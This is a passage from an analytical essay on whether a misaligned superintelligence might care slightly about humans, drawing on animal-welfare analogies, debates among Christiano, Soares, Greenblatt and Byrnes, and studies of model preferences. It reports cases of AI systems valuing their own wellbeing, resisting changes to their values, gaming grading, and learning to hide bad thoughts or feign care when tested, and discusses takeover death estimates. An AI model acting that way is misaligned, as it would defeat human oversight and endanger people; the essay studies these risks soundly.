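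As Godfrey-Smith describes her view, Korsgaard thinks people should not interfere with animals' activities and projects without good reason. Starvation sounds like a good reason to interfere, but so does the pain of a gazelle that a lion is eating, and rescuing the gazelle would interfere with the lion's project. When one animal wants to eat another, a rescuer can't decide what to do by respecting what animals want. Someone concerned only with total welfare would have to ask what happens to the lion's cubs, and to the grass once there are more gazelles.

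Predators are only part of the problem. Many fish lay thousands of eggs, but in a stable population only about two offspring per pair survive to breed. So a pair that lays 10,000 eggs loses about 9,998 young, many within days of hatching. If newly hatched fish can suffer, most lives in that population may be short and bad. Birch says that research on vertebrate sentience should now focus on young and larval animals, which would help show how bad the situation is.

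Sebo thinks people can no longer simply leave animals alone, because farming, building and pollution affect them everywhere. The Dutch animals couldn't leave to find food because people had fenced them in. Sebo argues that people have at least a weak responsibility to improve many animals' lives, either because people have a general duty to help or because they may be causing the harm. Birch mostly sets aside the question of helping.

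Even so, a duty to help would not justify redesigning nature. In *The ant you can save*, Sebo and Andreas Mogensen imagine someone who notices an ant struggling in a puddle and could tip in a leaf for it to climb out on. Helping the ant takes a moment and would probably do little damage. But a plan to eliminate predators could cause more suffering than it prevented, and nobody knows enough to rule that out.

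Some larger projects look more promising. European countries have nearly eliminated rabies in foxes by scattering bait that contains a vaccine, mainly to protect people and their pets. The foxes eat it willingly, avoid a horrible death and go on living as they did before. However, voles may be worse off because more foxes survive to eat them.

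## Would an AI trained on human data care about humans at least a little?

People donate only a few millionths of world output to charities for farmed animals. Christiano and Greenblatt both think an AI could keep humans alive with a billionth of its resources or less. If they are right, a superintelligence could care about humans a thousandth as much as people care about farmed animals and still keep them alive. An AI that learned about the world from human writing might pick up that much concern without anyone intending it to.

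### A very small amount of kindness

Christiano made this argument in the comments under an essay by Soares, who had written that AIs would not automatically share the concern many people feel for all kinds of beings. Christiano uses "kindness" to mean using some resources to help existing weak agents get what they want. Someone who is kind to cows in this sense tries to find out what the existing cows want, rather than replacing them with more attractive cows.

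He thinks humanity as a whole would spend well over a millionth of its resources on this. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. Someone confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth would have to be confident that it would be a million times less kind than the only known example.

A mind with many separate preferences also has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose an AI's preferences came in 1,000 independent parts, each with one chance in a thousand of being kind. The chance that at least one part was kind would be

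1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

It would be much lower if the parts weren't independent, for example because a single training goal had shaped them all.

One objection is that kindness may be a human quirk, and that every species is tempted to think its own quirks are common. Christiano accepts that this would be a good reply to someone who expected AIs to like art because humans do. But he argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it, so people aren't asking about kindness just because they happen to have it.

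Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents, such as people's need to trade favours, their use of empathy to understand others, and their religions. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky gives aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AIs almost none. Christiano thinks the length of the list makes it less likely that humans are unusual in being kind. If ten separate things each make humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have some of them, or different ones with the same effect.

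He takes one counterargument more seriously, which is that companies keep training an AI as it grows cleverer, whereas evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were still fairly stupid. If kindness reduces the AI's reward, enough training will remove it. But much of a chatbot's training encourages kindness, because it consists of imitating and pleasing people. One reader came away thinking it more likely that evolved aliens would be kind, but still doubted that AIs would be.

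Christiano's argument is a good reason not to be nearly certain that an AI would have no kindness at all. It is a weaker reason to expect kindness, since one example is little evidence of how common kindness is among minds made in a completely different way.

### Help that nobody asked for

Soares replied that many motives could be described as "helping weak agents get what they want", and that most would turn out badly for humans. If an AI simply granted wishes, only unusually careful people would avoid ruining themselves. An AI would also have to decide what satisfying a baby's preferences means, including whether to let the baby grow up. It could go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests, or what they would want after long, careful thought.

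He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but he would rather spend it in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. An AI could similarly find an option that it considered better than leaving humans as they are and that took no more resources.

Christiano answered that when most people learn that someone hates the help they are offering, they try something else. He imagines a weak species that can talk and is wondering whether the humans about to arrive will murder it. In his example, the humans care slightly about these creatures and gain nothing by killing them. He doesn't think the humans would need a perfect theory of what the creatures want in order to avoid doing something the creatures consider as bad as murder.

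Soares described a slower kind of harm, in which people agree to every change and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to giving great power to teenagers, some of whom would commit themselves forever to a silly philosophy. Another participant asked why someone afraid of doing such harm wouldn't just leave the creatures alone. By the end of the discussion, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than before that a misaligned AI would keep humans and warp them instead of killing them, though the only probability he gave was at least one in a thousand.

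Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different problem, that an AI might care about something human-like but prefer an idealised version to the people who exist. He expects that after enough reflection, he would himself stop giving minds special consideration just because they were alive in 2022. Christiano pointed out that this is a prediction about what humans would come to want, so if it is right, the problem isn't unique to AI.

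Avoiding murder does seem easier than giving people the best possible future. A superintelligence could also ask people what they wanted, which the managers of the Dutch reserve couldn't do with their deer. But asking helps only if the AI acts on the answers, and an AI that cared slightly about humans might not care about following their wishes.

### When other wants win

Most people mildly wish chickens well, but their desire to eat them is stronger. A superintelligence could similarly have a mild wish for people to flourish and a much stronger wish to use their planet for something else. Christiano leaves this possibility open, disputing only the claim that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms.

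Training that left an AI with a trillionth part of kindness could also leave it with similar traces of other human traits, such as pleasure in having power over others or in an enemy's suffering. One commenter would rather be killed than find out what an AI with such mixed motives would do with humanity. Christiano considers spite less likely than kindness because training would seldom reward it. The commenter answered that AIs might learn spite by competing with one another, or from developers' attempts to teach them a sense of justice.

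Human data also comes from all kinds of people. A LessWrong reader points out that humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and that a model able to imitate either could behave like either under the right conditions. Another reader expects that training a model to be helpful would make it kinder than its raw data alone would, and that training it for many other goals would make it less kind.

Even a purely kind motive has to compete with everything else an AI could do with the same matter. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that a kilogram of matter could eventually perform 10³⁵ operations per second. If a person weighs 80 kg and needs a hundred times that much matter to live comfortably, keeping one person alive for one second uses up

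8,000 × 10³⁵ ≈ 10³⁹ operations,

which would take all of today's computers about three billion years. Greenblatt replied by asking whether humans would turn an inhabited planet into computers when the inhabitants wanted to go on living there. He thinks many wouldn't, because some minds care about more than how matter ends up arranged. The commenter then imagined aliens who plan to build a paperclip maximiser and let it kill them all, children included, and predicted that many humans would demand to stop them by force.

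Competition between AIs could also gradually eliminate a small concern for humans. AIs will probably build other AIs with slightly different values, and those that seize more resources will have more successors. If concern for humans slows an AI down, it would become rarer with each generation until AIs learned to coordinate well enough to stop competing.

How fast this happens depends on how much the concern slows an AI down. Suppose kind and unkind AIs start in equal numbers, and kind ones multiply more slowly by a fraction *c* each generation. After *n* generations there are (1 − *c*)ⁿ kind AIs for every unkind one.

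| Slowdown in each generation | Kind AIs per unkind AI after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| A billionth | 0.999999 |
| A thousandth | 0.37 |
| A hundredth | 0.00004 |

Competition would put little pressure on an AI to give up a kindness that took a billionth of its resources. The danger to humans comes early, while the AIs are still on Earth and sparing humans means holding back industry. If an AI's industry doubled every month, waiting one month would leave it half the size of a rival that didn't wait. A patient AI could act exactly like its ruthless rivals until the competition was over, still intending to be kind afterwards, but the humans might be dead by then.

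### Imitation and ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) accepts that today's language models are mostly decent but expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be a ruthless sociopath. He means an AI that lies, cheats and steals whenever it gains by doing so, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies.

He begins by observing that a machine acting at random would almost never found a successful company or invent a new science. Something must explain how a capable AI finds the right actions, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice:

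- **Imitation:** the AI predicts what a skilled human would do, and does it.
- **Goal-seeking:** the AI wants certain results and searches for actions that bring them about.

An AI that imitates people is decent because most of them are, whereas one that pursues goals finds whatever methods work, including ones its makers never had in mind. If its goal is to make a human happy, it may find that drugging her works best. If training punishes it for lying, it may learn to lie without getting caught. Byrnes notes that researchers who built goal-seeking systems in the 2010s will remember this sort of behaviour well.

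He believes language models get nearly all their abilities from the first stage of training, when they learn to predict human text, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. He argues that if models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and someone will eventually build a superintelligence another way. Anyone who does get language models far beyond human knowledge will do so by turning them into goal-seekers. In both cases, he thinks the superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone first invents a way to prevent it.

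To explain why imitation isn't enough, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. Humans got from the Stone Age to modern industry without outside help. To do the same, the models would have to keep learning, and they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. Errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right. If they instead kept whatever worked, then over the centuries more of what was in their minds would come from that test and less from the human text they started with.

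Humans pursue goals too, and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes has proposed that this is because of an inborn circuit for sympathy, and he is trying to work out how programmers could give an AI something similar.

Commenters questioned whether there are only two options. One suggested that developers could keep training a model's character while it learned, and that the model could judge new lessons by the values it already had, as people do. He thinks this would more likely than not produce nice AIs, though he is more nervous about superintelligence. Byrnes replied that any learning process needs some standard of success to keep it from going wrong, and that over a long enough time the standard would displace the character.

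Another commenter argued that if he only pretended to care about his friends, and exploited them whenever he could get away with it, he would eventually give himself away. He thought the pressure to seem trustworthy had made many of our ancestors actually trustworthy, and that developers can watch an AI far more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes thinks pretending is hard for most people because it upsets them, not because it is complicated. After all, anyone can discuss a television character and then the actor without mixing them up. And if developers read an AI's thoughts and train away the bad ones, they may only teach it to hide them.

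A further objection is that a goal-seeker plans using its own model of the world, and will often fail if its plans exploit flaws in that model. The techniques that stop it from fooling itself about whether a bridge will stand might also stop it from fooling itself about whether it has kept a promise. This is plausible, but it would help humans only if the AI already cared about keeping promises.

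Language models are increasingly trained with reinforcement learning, which partly tests Byrnes's view. If he is right, models should become more ruthless as they depend on it more. One commenter asked whether he would change his mind if models stayed decent even when reinforcement learning dominated their training. Byrnes answered that the amount of computing spent on it is the wrong measure. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts before reinforcement learning and nearly every time afterwards, the training has mostly made reliable an ability that came from imitation. Byrnes cites several papers from 2025 to support this claim.

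He also listed results that would confuse him if the model nevertheless turned out decent.

| Result | Would it confuse Byrnes? |
|---|---|
| A company skips imitation and uses only reinforcement learning | Definitely |
| Reinforcement learning makes a model's written reasoning unrecognisable in any language | Probably |
| A model does things it had almost no chance of doing before reinforcement learning, such as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | Maybe |

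Leading chatbots still begin with imitation, so they can't provide the first result. They have become much more capable since Byrnes wrote in February 2026, so his claim that they will never get far beyond human knowledge looks doubtful. But if that claim is wrong, he has a second argument, that models get beyond human knowledge because training has turned them into goal-seekers. To test this, we would need to know how much of their new ability comes from reinforcement learning, as well as how they behave.

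### Measuring what models prefer

Researchers have tried to measure what language models value by giving them thousands of choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of possible states of the world, drawn from a set of 500, and asked which state in each pair the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

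They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard bell curve's running total. If *x* is ahead by one unit and the square root also equals one, the model picks *x* 84% of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern better and contradicted themselves less. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in under 1% of the cases sampled.

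To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that saving *N* people from a given country is worth *a* ln *N* + *b*. On such a curve, going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much as going from 100 to 200. If two countries have the same *a*, then one life from the first is worth

e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*)

lives from the second. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life came out equal to about ten American lives, so the exponent would be about 2.3. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Other results were mixed. More capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, but also to having their own values changed.

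The exchange rates depend heavily on wording. A LessWrong reader who reran part of the experiment found that GPT-4o mini chose to receive $30 over saving someone from a terminal illness 68% of the time. Its explanation suggested that it had interpreted the options as pieces of news and picked the one it would rather hear. When the reader spelled out that taking the money meant the person would die, it saved the person more than 99.9% of the time. Preferences between nationalities and religions also became much weaker. Mazeika couldn't reproduce the $30 result. Other researchers found that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally once it could give a neutral answer.

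The task a model is doing also affects how it values outcomes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death there when writing school essays, but it did so for none of them when writing news articles or Reddit posts, or when it had no task.

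Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found an even greater effect for questions about a model's own treatment, such as shutdown or loss of memory. Hung put 15 outcomes to eight models in five question formats, including the one Mazeika and colleagues used. Three models gave too few usable answers. For the other five, 87.6% of the variation between models depended on the format, and Hung estimates that a reliable ranking would require about 38 formats. None of these outcomes involved human lives, but the result is good reason to distrust any precise exchange rate from a single format. The broad preference for saving lives over receiving money is much better supported, because Trhlik and colleagues found it in every setting.

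Choices that a model has to act on may be better evidence of its preferences than answers to hypothetical questions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, many of which training goals didn't explain. This supports Christiano's view that an AI can acquire preferences nobody gave it, but such preferences needn't be kind. For example, in the Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to ones about curing cancer.

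### Leather jackets and bullfights

Human lives rank high in most of these tests, so animals may be a better guide to how models treat beings that rank lower. Models seem to have copied human attitudes to animals quite closely, including the inconsistencies. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* describes research in which models' answers were empathetic toward dogs and dolphins but dismissive of the welfare of pigs and chickens.

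*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 remarks, such as someone saying they love their new pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% of the remarks as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned 49% of the remarks about fur, 38% about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat. A Western public might rank these in roughly the same order. More capable models were not consistently more or less critical.

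The same researchers gave seven models questions that psychologists had already asked people, including the one about the sinking boats. The models agreed with openly speciesist statements slightly less than people do, but they chose to save one human over several animals more often than people do. When the human and the animal had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference for the human, and they tended to save the animal when its abilities were greater.

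Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models may give more weight to mental capacity than to species. If a superintelligence did the same, people could lose out, because it would compare them with far more capable minds. But the models' training data probably included the questionnaires used to test them, so they may have learned which answers look ethical.

Other tests have similar problems. According to Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*, models in the first AnimalHarmBench gave more harmful answers when asked whether experimenting on an animal was "okay" than when asked whether it was "problematic". Its successor, Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, scores several aspects of a model's moral reasoning. Some of its questions, such as a request for help with a business proposal for protein bars made from crickets, raise welfare only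 indirectly. Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) still argue in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* that existing tests mostly ask single, explicit questions, whereas in everyday use animal welfare is often at stake without anyone mentioning it.

*Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* describes a test closer to everyday use. Ten leading models get real booking tools and a customer who wants something to do on a trip and doesn't mention animals. Booking at random would avoid harming animals about 65% of the time. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models only 19% to 40%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did worst.

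The designers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the customer's request, so the models could have chosen it without any hostility toward bulls. They gave the request more weight than the welfare of animals nobody had mentioned, as many human travel agents would. A model can condemn cruelty in conversation and ignore it while doing another task, and most people do the same when they choose what to eat.

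### How many people would survive a takeover?

Christiano thinks AIs may be slightly kind, but he still gives an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. In November 2026 he warned of a high risk of a takeover within three years. Much like Byrnes, he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

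In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average and humanity would have about a 25% chance of going extinct. He considers three causes.

| Cause | Chance that it leads to extinction |
|---|---|
| The AI's industry makes Earth unlivable | 15% |
| Killing people helps the AI take or keep power | 5% |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% |

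These come to roughly 25%. If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die anyway, so the average share who die is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%.

He counts people as dead if the AI rewires their brains against their will to make them approve of it, or uploads them when they would object even after thinking it over.

For the first cause, Greenblatt starts from his 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people. He allows about a 20% chance that the motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs, or never gets round to it. People and organisations are bad at doing things they care about only very slightly, and an AI might be too. This leaves a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motive exists and is enough. He raises this to about a 75% chance that industry doesn't kill a large share of humanity, to account for AIs that care more or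 don't want fast growth.

How many people die during the takeover itself depends on how strong the AI is. A weaker AI has more to fear from people and might release a virus to stop them from fighting back. Failed attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt notes that coups often involve surprisingly little killing. Critics objected that coup leaders want living subjects to rule, and an AI wouldn't. That seems right, but his other reason does apply to AIs. Mass killing could provoke a stronger response from the survivors, and an AI that gained power gradually might never need to kill on that scale.

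Discussion with critics made him somewhat more pessimistic. He raised the chance that industry kills most people from about 25% to about 35%, and put the chance of an outcome effectively like extinction at about 25%. He sees a 35% chance that an AI would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive and, separately, a 75% chance that trade would give it a reason to do so. The trade could be with aliens, or with humans who kept control in other branches of reality. The second estimate assumes that the AI takes such trade seriously and that nobody offers it more to do something else.

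Most of Greenblatt's optimism therefore comes from trade. Without it, his figures imply only about a one-in-three chance that the AI has even this small motive to spare people. One critic puts the chance of kindness at no more than 25% and is also less hopeful about trade, because an AI unsure who its customers will be might store people so that it could sell them to either collectors or benefactors. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that those humans consider about as bad as death. He also thinks that whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely should make little difference to what people do now, because even the survivors would have lost control of the future.

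## How might an AI's concern for humans differ from human concern?

If a superintelligence cares about humans, people may survive its takeover, but how they live afterwards depends on what its concern aims at. Suppose a woman refuses treatment for a cancer that the AI could easily cure. An AI whose concern had only one aim might treat her and everyone else as follows, depending on the aim.

| What the AI wants | How people would probably live | What happens to the woman |
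|---|---|---|
| Humans exist | In a small, protected population | It cures her only if the population needs her |
| Human lives go well | In comfort, under close management | It cures her anyway, and perhaps alters her mind so that she is glad |
| Humans get what they want | Much as they ask to, within a budget | It lets her refuse, unless it decides that she would want the cure on reflection |
| Humans run their own affairs | In their own towns, with their own wars and diseases | It leaves her to her doctors, who may have no cure |
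| A record of humanity exists | They don't | It scans her and has no further use for her |

A good human doctor has several of these aims at once, and they limit one another. She wants her patient to get well, so she argues with a refusal, but she goes no further because she respects the patient's right to decide. An AI might learn the same aims from human writing but weigh them differently. If it respected refusals even slightly less than the doctor does, it could treat the patient by force.

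### Saving a species

In wildlife conservation, a powerful species tries to preserve weaker ones. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, even though other zoos had offered to take him. The staff cared about giraffes, but they wanted the zoo population to stay genetically varied, and the European breeding programme already had plenty of giraffes with genes like his.

Saving a species can also mean taking away its members' freedom. By 1987 only 27 California condors were left, and biologists caught the last wild one to breed the birds in captivity. The plan worked, and hundreds now fly free.

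An AI that wanted to preserve humanity as a species would need surprisingly few people. If a population has *N* breeding adults, all equally likely to have children, the share of its genetic variety that remains after *t* generations is about

(1 − 1/(2*N*))ᵗ.

| Breeding adults | Variety left after 100 generations (about 2,500 years) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 37% |
| 500 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Five thousand people are less than a millionth of those now alive, and with frozen eggs and sperm the AI would need even fewer. If it also wanted 1,000 speakers for each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, it would need seven million people, which is still less than a thousandth of those now alive.

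People can care about both a species and its individual members. Many people who work with wild animals love them individually, and Marius's death caused an international outcry. But when the two concerns conflict, the animals can't argue their own case, and Marius was killed even though many people argued for sparing him.

### Improving on the original

Conservationists mostly try to keep animals as they are. But in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that people who set out to preserve the environment might change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals or adjusting nature to human tastes. If foxes ate pellets and rabbits died painlessly of old age, many visitors would think the wood had been improved. An AI that cared about something like humans might likewise make what it considered improvements to humanity and end up with an altered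 copy.

Nobody knows what such an AI would count as an improvement. In the exchange collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, Habryka speculates that for a language model, the ideal human might be a mental process even better than people at producing internet text. He also thinks that respecting what existing creatures want could stop making sense to an AI as its understanding grows. An AI might come to regard "what humans want" as a confused notion and drop it without feeling any harsher, just as people who stopped believing in the gods of the sky didn't feel that they had betrayed them.

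Greenblatt replied that he finds this an implausible prediction about people. He thinks most humans, however long they reflected, would want to preserve others who wished to go on living. He might accept that his own existence should end in favour of something better, partly because he would now accept that judgement from a more thoughtful version of himself. He probably wouldn't make that choice for someone who objected.

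The disagreement is partly about whether to value things for their features or as particular things. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep something valuable even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Few parents, for example, would exchange their daughter for a cleverer girl. An AI that valued humans the way parents value a child would not want to replace them with improved copies, but one that valued them the way an office values its computers would replace them as soon as it could get better ones. Saying that an AI cares about humans "a little" doesn't specify which way it values them.

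### Taking niceness apart

One contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* expects an AI to break the concepts "niceness" and "human" into parts and build something that fits each concept better but is worthless to us. Similarly, someone who loves her country's culture as a whole may dislike parts of it, and if she could rewrite every detail, her equally patriotic neighbours might find the result abhorrent. Many people who love dogs would make them more obedient, prettier and less messy if they could, and some would be content with a robot.

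A simple model shows how a close match between the AI's values and ours could still go wrong. Suppose 100 features of human life matter to people, and the AI's concern responds to 90 of them. If it rebuilds humanity from scratch, the other ten turn out however suits its remaining goals. If each has an even chance of turning out acceptably, the chance that all ten do is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. But if the AI leaves existing people as they are, all ten survive, even though it never knew that they mattered. A match of 90% may therefore be good enough for an AI that hesitates to change people, and disastrous for one that doesn't.

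Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and most people do want descendants. But they might happily replace DNA with something more durable, and then they would have no genes to pass on. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value genetic success, the future would not be particularly good.

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares describes how an AI might lose its niceness by reflecting on it. Suppose training has made it nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. Once it notices that it ignores people it can't see, it could resolve the inconsistency by being nice to everyone or by dropping niceness altogether, and a small difference in how it reflects could decide which. He gives the example of a person who greatly enjoys sneering at opponents but has a faint doubt about it, and who eventually stops because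 of that doubt. The example is a good reason to think that reflection is unpredictable, but the faint motive that prevails in it is the kinder one, so a faint kindness in an AI might also grow.

The contributor accepts friendship as an exception. Most people, even with godlike power, would not take their friends apart and reassemble them to suit their own tastes. The contributor doesn't expect an AI to have this kind of concern, because human caring went through a long process of correction that an AI's would not.

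### Carers who had to listen

According to the contributor, people learned to care better over thousands of years because those who received bad care pushed back and often had enough power to make their carers change. Neither evolution nor good intentions taught people to care well, and a medieval person with a superintelligence's power would probably make his loved ones miserable.

Canada's residential schools show how slow this can be. From the 1880s, the government and churches put about 150,000 Indigenous children into boarding schools meant to assimilate them into white society. Many of those responsible believed they were helping. The last schools closed in the 1990s. Former pupils gave evidence, sued and won a national settlement in 2006, and the prime minister apologised in 2008. The former pupils could achieve this because they had courts, votes and a public that might listen.

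Humans can correct an AI in a similar way while they still control it. Developers can test a model in more situations than any carer meets in a lifetime, and retrain it when people complain. But this training rewards care that looks good to whoever is judging, so a model could learn to show care only when it is being tested. After a takeover, people could still complain, but no court could compel the AI to change. The contributor therefore expects an AI to care about humans as people care about animals or cultures, which can't force anyone to care for them better.

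An AI trained on human writing has one advantage over the medieval carer: it starts with much of what earlier victims said, including the testimony of former pupils and the memoirs of badly treated patients. That should help it avoid old mistakes. But a superintelligence could also edit someone's memories or run ten copies of her, and there is no testimony yet from anyone who has experienced either. It would have to listen to the first people it did this to. An AI still unsure of what humans want, like the one Russell proposes, would treat their complaints as evidence, while one that was sure it knew best might treat them as a symptom to cure.

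### Hinton's artificial mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind today's AI, wants AIs to care about people as mothers care about babies. He proposed this at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, according to Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*. Hinton thinks companies will fail to keep AIs submissive, because a much cleverer AI could manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He also expects a clever AI to try to stay alive and gain more control, whatever its other goals. A baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

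But a baby controls very little. Its crying can get its mother out of bed, but she decides what it eats and whether it has an injection. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that people should never give up their dignity, and she wants AI to preserve human agency. Some of Hinton's own remarks strengthen her objection. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* describes a slide of his about AIs wanting humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential". In September 2026 he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control, because that is how to get things done, as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Human parents usually hope that their children will one day decide things for themselves, but people with an artificial mother might never get to.

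Hinton's reply is "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." If those are the only possibilities, being parented is clearly better. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and spoke at the same conference, would prefer humans and AIs to form collaborative relationships. That would leave people more freedom. But once the AI could do everything better, people might have little to contribute, and the AI would need some other reason to keep them as partners.

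As TechCentral.ie reports, the philosopher Paul Thagard points out that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and nerve cells that computers lack. Machines could at best simulate it, and a simulation might stop when the incentives change. An AI therefore wouldn't acquire maternal feelings the way mammals do, but this doesn't rule out a program with a lasting motive to protect someone, which is what a baby needs to be safe.

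Motherhood may also be a poor model for looking after eight billion people. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, observes that care typically arises in close personal relationships and fits badly with moral theories that apply the same principles to everyone. A mother puts her own child before other people's children. An AI that cared for everyone as a mother does would have to decide what to do when two countries went to war. If it had instead bonded with one company's customers, it might leave everyone else worse off than if it didn't exist.

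Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to build maternal instincts into an AI. He argued in 2025 that most AIs with the instinct wouldn't want to remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people for the same reason. By October 2026 Hinton was asking whether a protective drive could last in an AI able to change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). The argument about rebuilt niceness gives him reason to worry, because an AI could keep its maternal instinct but revise its idea of what counts as a baby so that humans no longer qualify.

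### Would curiosity be enough?

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has suggested that curiosity could lead an AI to spare humans, a motive that involves no affection. In an April 2023 television interview, he said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. He compared this to how people treat chimpanzees, which they could exterminate but are glad to have around.

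Chimpanzees are a discouraging comparison. By common estimates, their population has fallen from about a million in 1900 to fewer than 300,000 today, mostly because people have hunted them and cleared their forests. People's interest in them has led to research and some reserves, but it hasn't protected most of their land.

Musk has also argued that a planet with people is more interesting than one without, as Earth is more interesting than Mars. That seems true, but instead of people, the AI could fill the planet with anything else it knew how to make, including minds it designed to surprise it.

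Even if nothing else were as interesting as humans, the AI could learn most of what there is to learn from a small sample. If one person in 10,000 has some unusual trait, the chance that at least one person in a group of 50,000 has it is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A defender could answer that people keep inventing things, so no sample taken today would capture what eight billion of them will do next century. This is a better argument for keeping a large and free population, if the AI finds each new thing people do worth the resources it takes.

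Curiosity could also lead to cruel experiments, such as starting a famine to see how people behave. The best counterargument is that interference changes the behavior being studied. Jane Goodall's team fed bananas to the chimpanzees they were studying in Tanzania, and found that this made the animals more aggressive. A careful AI observer might therefore leave people alone, but it would also have a reason not to help them in a famine it hadn't caused.

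### Leaving people alone

Christiano expects a kind AI to consult people and respect what they say, which he thinks often involves respecting their autonomy in practice. But someone has to decide which of a person's wishes count. The contributor who compares niceness to a culture points out that the wishes that count could be whatever the person craves at that moment. An AI that acted on such cravings might fill the universe with copies of people's minds, frozen in a moment of bliss.

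Nesov suggests starting from boundaries rather than preferences. He says being kind to someone roughly means treating her and her surroundings as a closed system, giving that system some computing power and letting it run without interference. The next step is to work out which outside influences the system can receive without being corrupted. He thinks talk of preferences encourages the AI to look for ways to intervene, while talk of boundaries encourages it to offer acceptable options and avoid manipulation.

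Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens who had something like factory farms. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter the aliens to escape. A person can show this restraint towards beings whose society he hates. An AI that showed the same restraint towards humans wouldn't need to share their values or find them appealing.

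Nesov concedes that people left alone can still ruin themselves, since the danger from AI comes from inside human society. An AI would also have to interfere at least once, to stop people from building a rival. One answer is for the AI to intervene only against disasters that nobody could recover from. That seems sensible, but people would then depend on the AI's judgment of which disasters those are.

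It also matters whether the AI draws the boundary around a group or around each person. If it draws the boundary around humanity or a country, it protects the group from outsiders but leaves a tyrant free to torture his subjects. If it draws the boundary around each person, it has to police everyone, including parents. Conservationists face the same choice when they decide whether to protect a herd or each deer in it.

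Another participant in the discussion compares an AI that mostly leaves people alone to Superman. He rescues people and arrests criminals in one city, but he could demand almost anything and nobody could stop him, so in effect he rules Earth, though he interferes little. Anyone content with this has accepted his power and only has views on how he should use it. Someone replied that power alone doesn't make someone a ruler, and that they would prefer no Superman but could settle for one who didn't intervene. On either view, people's freedom would depend on Superman not changing his mind.

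### Where an AI might care better

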